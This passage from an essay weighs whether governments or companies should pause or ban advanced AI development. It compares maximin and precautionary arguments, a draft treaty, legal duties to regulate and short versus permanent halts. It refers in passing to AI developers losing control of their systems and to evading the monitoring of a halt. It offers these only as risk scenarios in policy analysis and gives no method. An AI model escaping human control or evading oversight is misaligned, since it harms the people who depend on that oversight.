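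In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company can stop on its own and resume training if others don't follow. In the meantime, its staff could work on alignment and existing products. The option to resume limits how far ahead a rival could get, but the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are going to stop. A worldwide halt would largely remove the problem, unless somebody evaded the monitoring.

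A halt prolongs humanity's exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics. Bostrom warns that AI systems just short of general human ability might themselves help people make new biological weapons. Stopping at that level could leave the world with the dangerous tools but without the better defences that might have followed. Hendrycks answers that companies could use the pause to make existing models more secure and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

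### Does any of this rank with extinction?

A worldwide police state would be a catastrophe, but people would survive it and might eventually overthrow it. Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse, at least if one were clearly imminent. If tyranny is the worst that a halt could bring, maximin favours the halt, but Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, because the halt's worst outcome is also unacceptable.

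The other two dangers are harder to dismiss, because a reckless developer or an engineered pandemic might also kill everyone. The worst outcome would then be the same whether or not governments halted AI, so maximin would give no reason to prefer either option. A defender of the halt would have to argue that the evidence that continued AI development could cause extinction is much stronger than the evidence that a halt could.

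That argument works well for a short worldwide pause. Such a pause could lead to extinction through a pandemic only if the pandemic started before the delayed AI could help, killed everyone, and was something the AI would have prevented. It could lead to extinction through a secret project only if a developer evaded the monitoring and then lost control of its system. Both are possible, but the evidence for either is weaker than the evidence that open development at full speed could go wrong. The argument is less convincing for a company that stops alone for longer than its lead, since its rivals would continue in the open. It also weakens as a halt gets longer, because other disasters have more time to happen.

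If only people now alive count, extinction is still worse than a permanent ban, but by much less. Under a ban they would all still die, though over several decades. On Bostrom's figures, the average person would lose only about 40 more years to extinction than to a ban, which is small compared with the centuries of extra life they might miss in either case.

If future people count, extinction is far worse than a permanent ban, because extinction would prevent all their lives and a ban wouldn't. A defender of a permanent ban therefore relies heavily on the interests of future generations, but a defender of a short pause doesn't need to, since the pause may improve the prospects of people alive today.

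### A treaty and a legal duty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft agreement, supports a halt even though it admits that one would give up useful AI, create some risk of authoritarian rule, end the United States' lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections. It argues that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous and carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. It considers even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, and points out that society takes strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

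The comparison with nuclear safety is a good reason for strict precautions, but these don't usually mean a ban. Regulators can let a reactor run because engineers know how to reduce its risks to an acceptable level. The drafters' case for a halt therefore depends on their further claim that nobody can yet do the same for superintelligence. It also depends on enforcement, since the treaty would have to hold until the safety problems were solved, potentially for decades.

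In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that two legal rules together oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring a possible irreversible catastrophe. Human rights law also requires states to protect the right to life.

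If courts accepted this, a government could no longer cite disagreement among experts to justify doing nothing. But lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle in international law. A government might also meet a duty to regulate through safety tests, licences or limits on training, without a halt. The right to life also gives patients a claim to protection from disease, so by itself it can't settle how long a state may delay a technology that might cure them.

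Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would restrain AI considerably, but he worries about how real governments would do it. His greatest concerns are that international control could concentrate power and that badly designed restraint could give authoritarian states an advantage. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which only stops progress, from "green-lighting", which allows further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organise because countries might have to let inspectors assess sensitive algorithms. A halt without green-lighting has no orderly way to end, so the kind of halt that is easiest to agree on may also be the most likely to last.

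### A short pause and a permanent ban

Under Steel's consistency test, a version of the precautionary principle that recommends a halt must not also recommend against it. Whether the principle passes depends on how long the halt lasts and which harms trigger the principle. Suppose the short pause covers every country for one year, after which development resumes unless tests show that it is still too dangerous. Suppose also that a harm triggers the principle only if people understand how it could happen and have independent evidence for it.

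| Harm that triggers the principle | Continuing | One-year conditional pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent loss of control to AI | Yes | No | No, if enforcement holds |
| Any permanent catastrophe for humanity, including lasting tyranny or the loss of advanced AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| A million avoidable deaths | Yes | Yes, if it delays cures that would save a million people a year | Yes |

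Under the first condition, both precautions pass. If a year is long enough to make development safe, Steel's efficiency test then favours the pause because it has smaller downsides. Under the third condition, both fail. The pause would trigger the principle if it caused a one-year delay in cures that would save about one in 60 of the people who die each year.

Under the second condition, a permanent ban and a one-year pause get different verdicts. A permanent ban gives up advanced AI by definition and would probably need increasingly intrusive enforcement, so the principle forbids both the ban and continued development. On the available evidence, a one-year pause does neither of these things, so it passes.

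The advantage of a pause depends on the tests that decide whether it ends. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five, but one with a 10% risk passes nine out of ten. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't prove that any system is safe. If governments insist on proof, they may renew the pause every year until it amounts to a ban. They would therefore have to repeat Steel's test at each renewal, counting the enforcement measures already in place and the deaths that another year of the pause would add.
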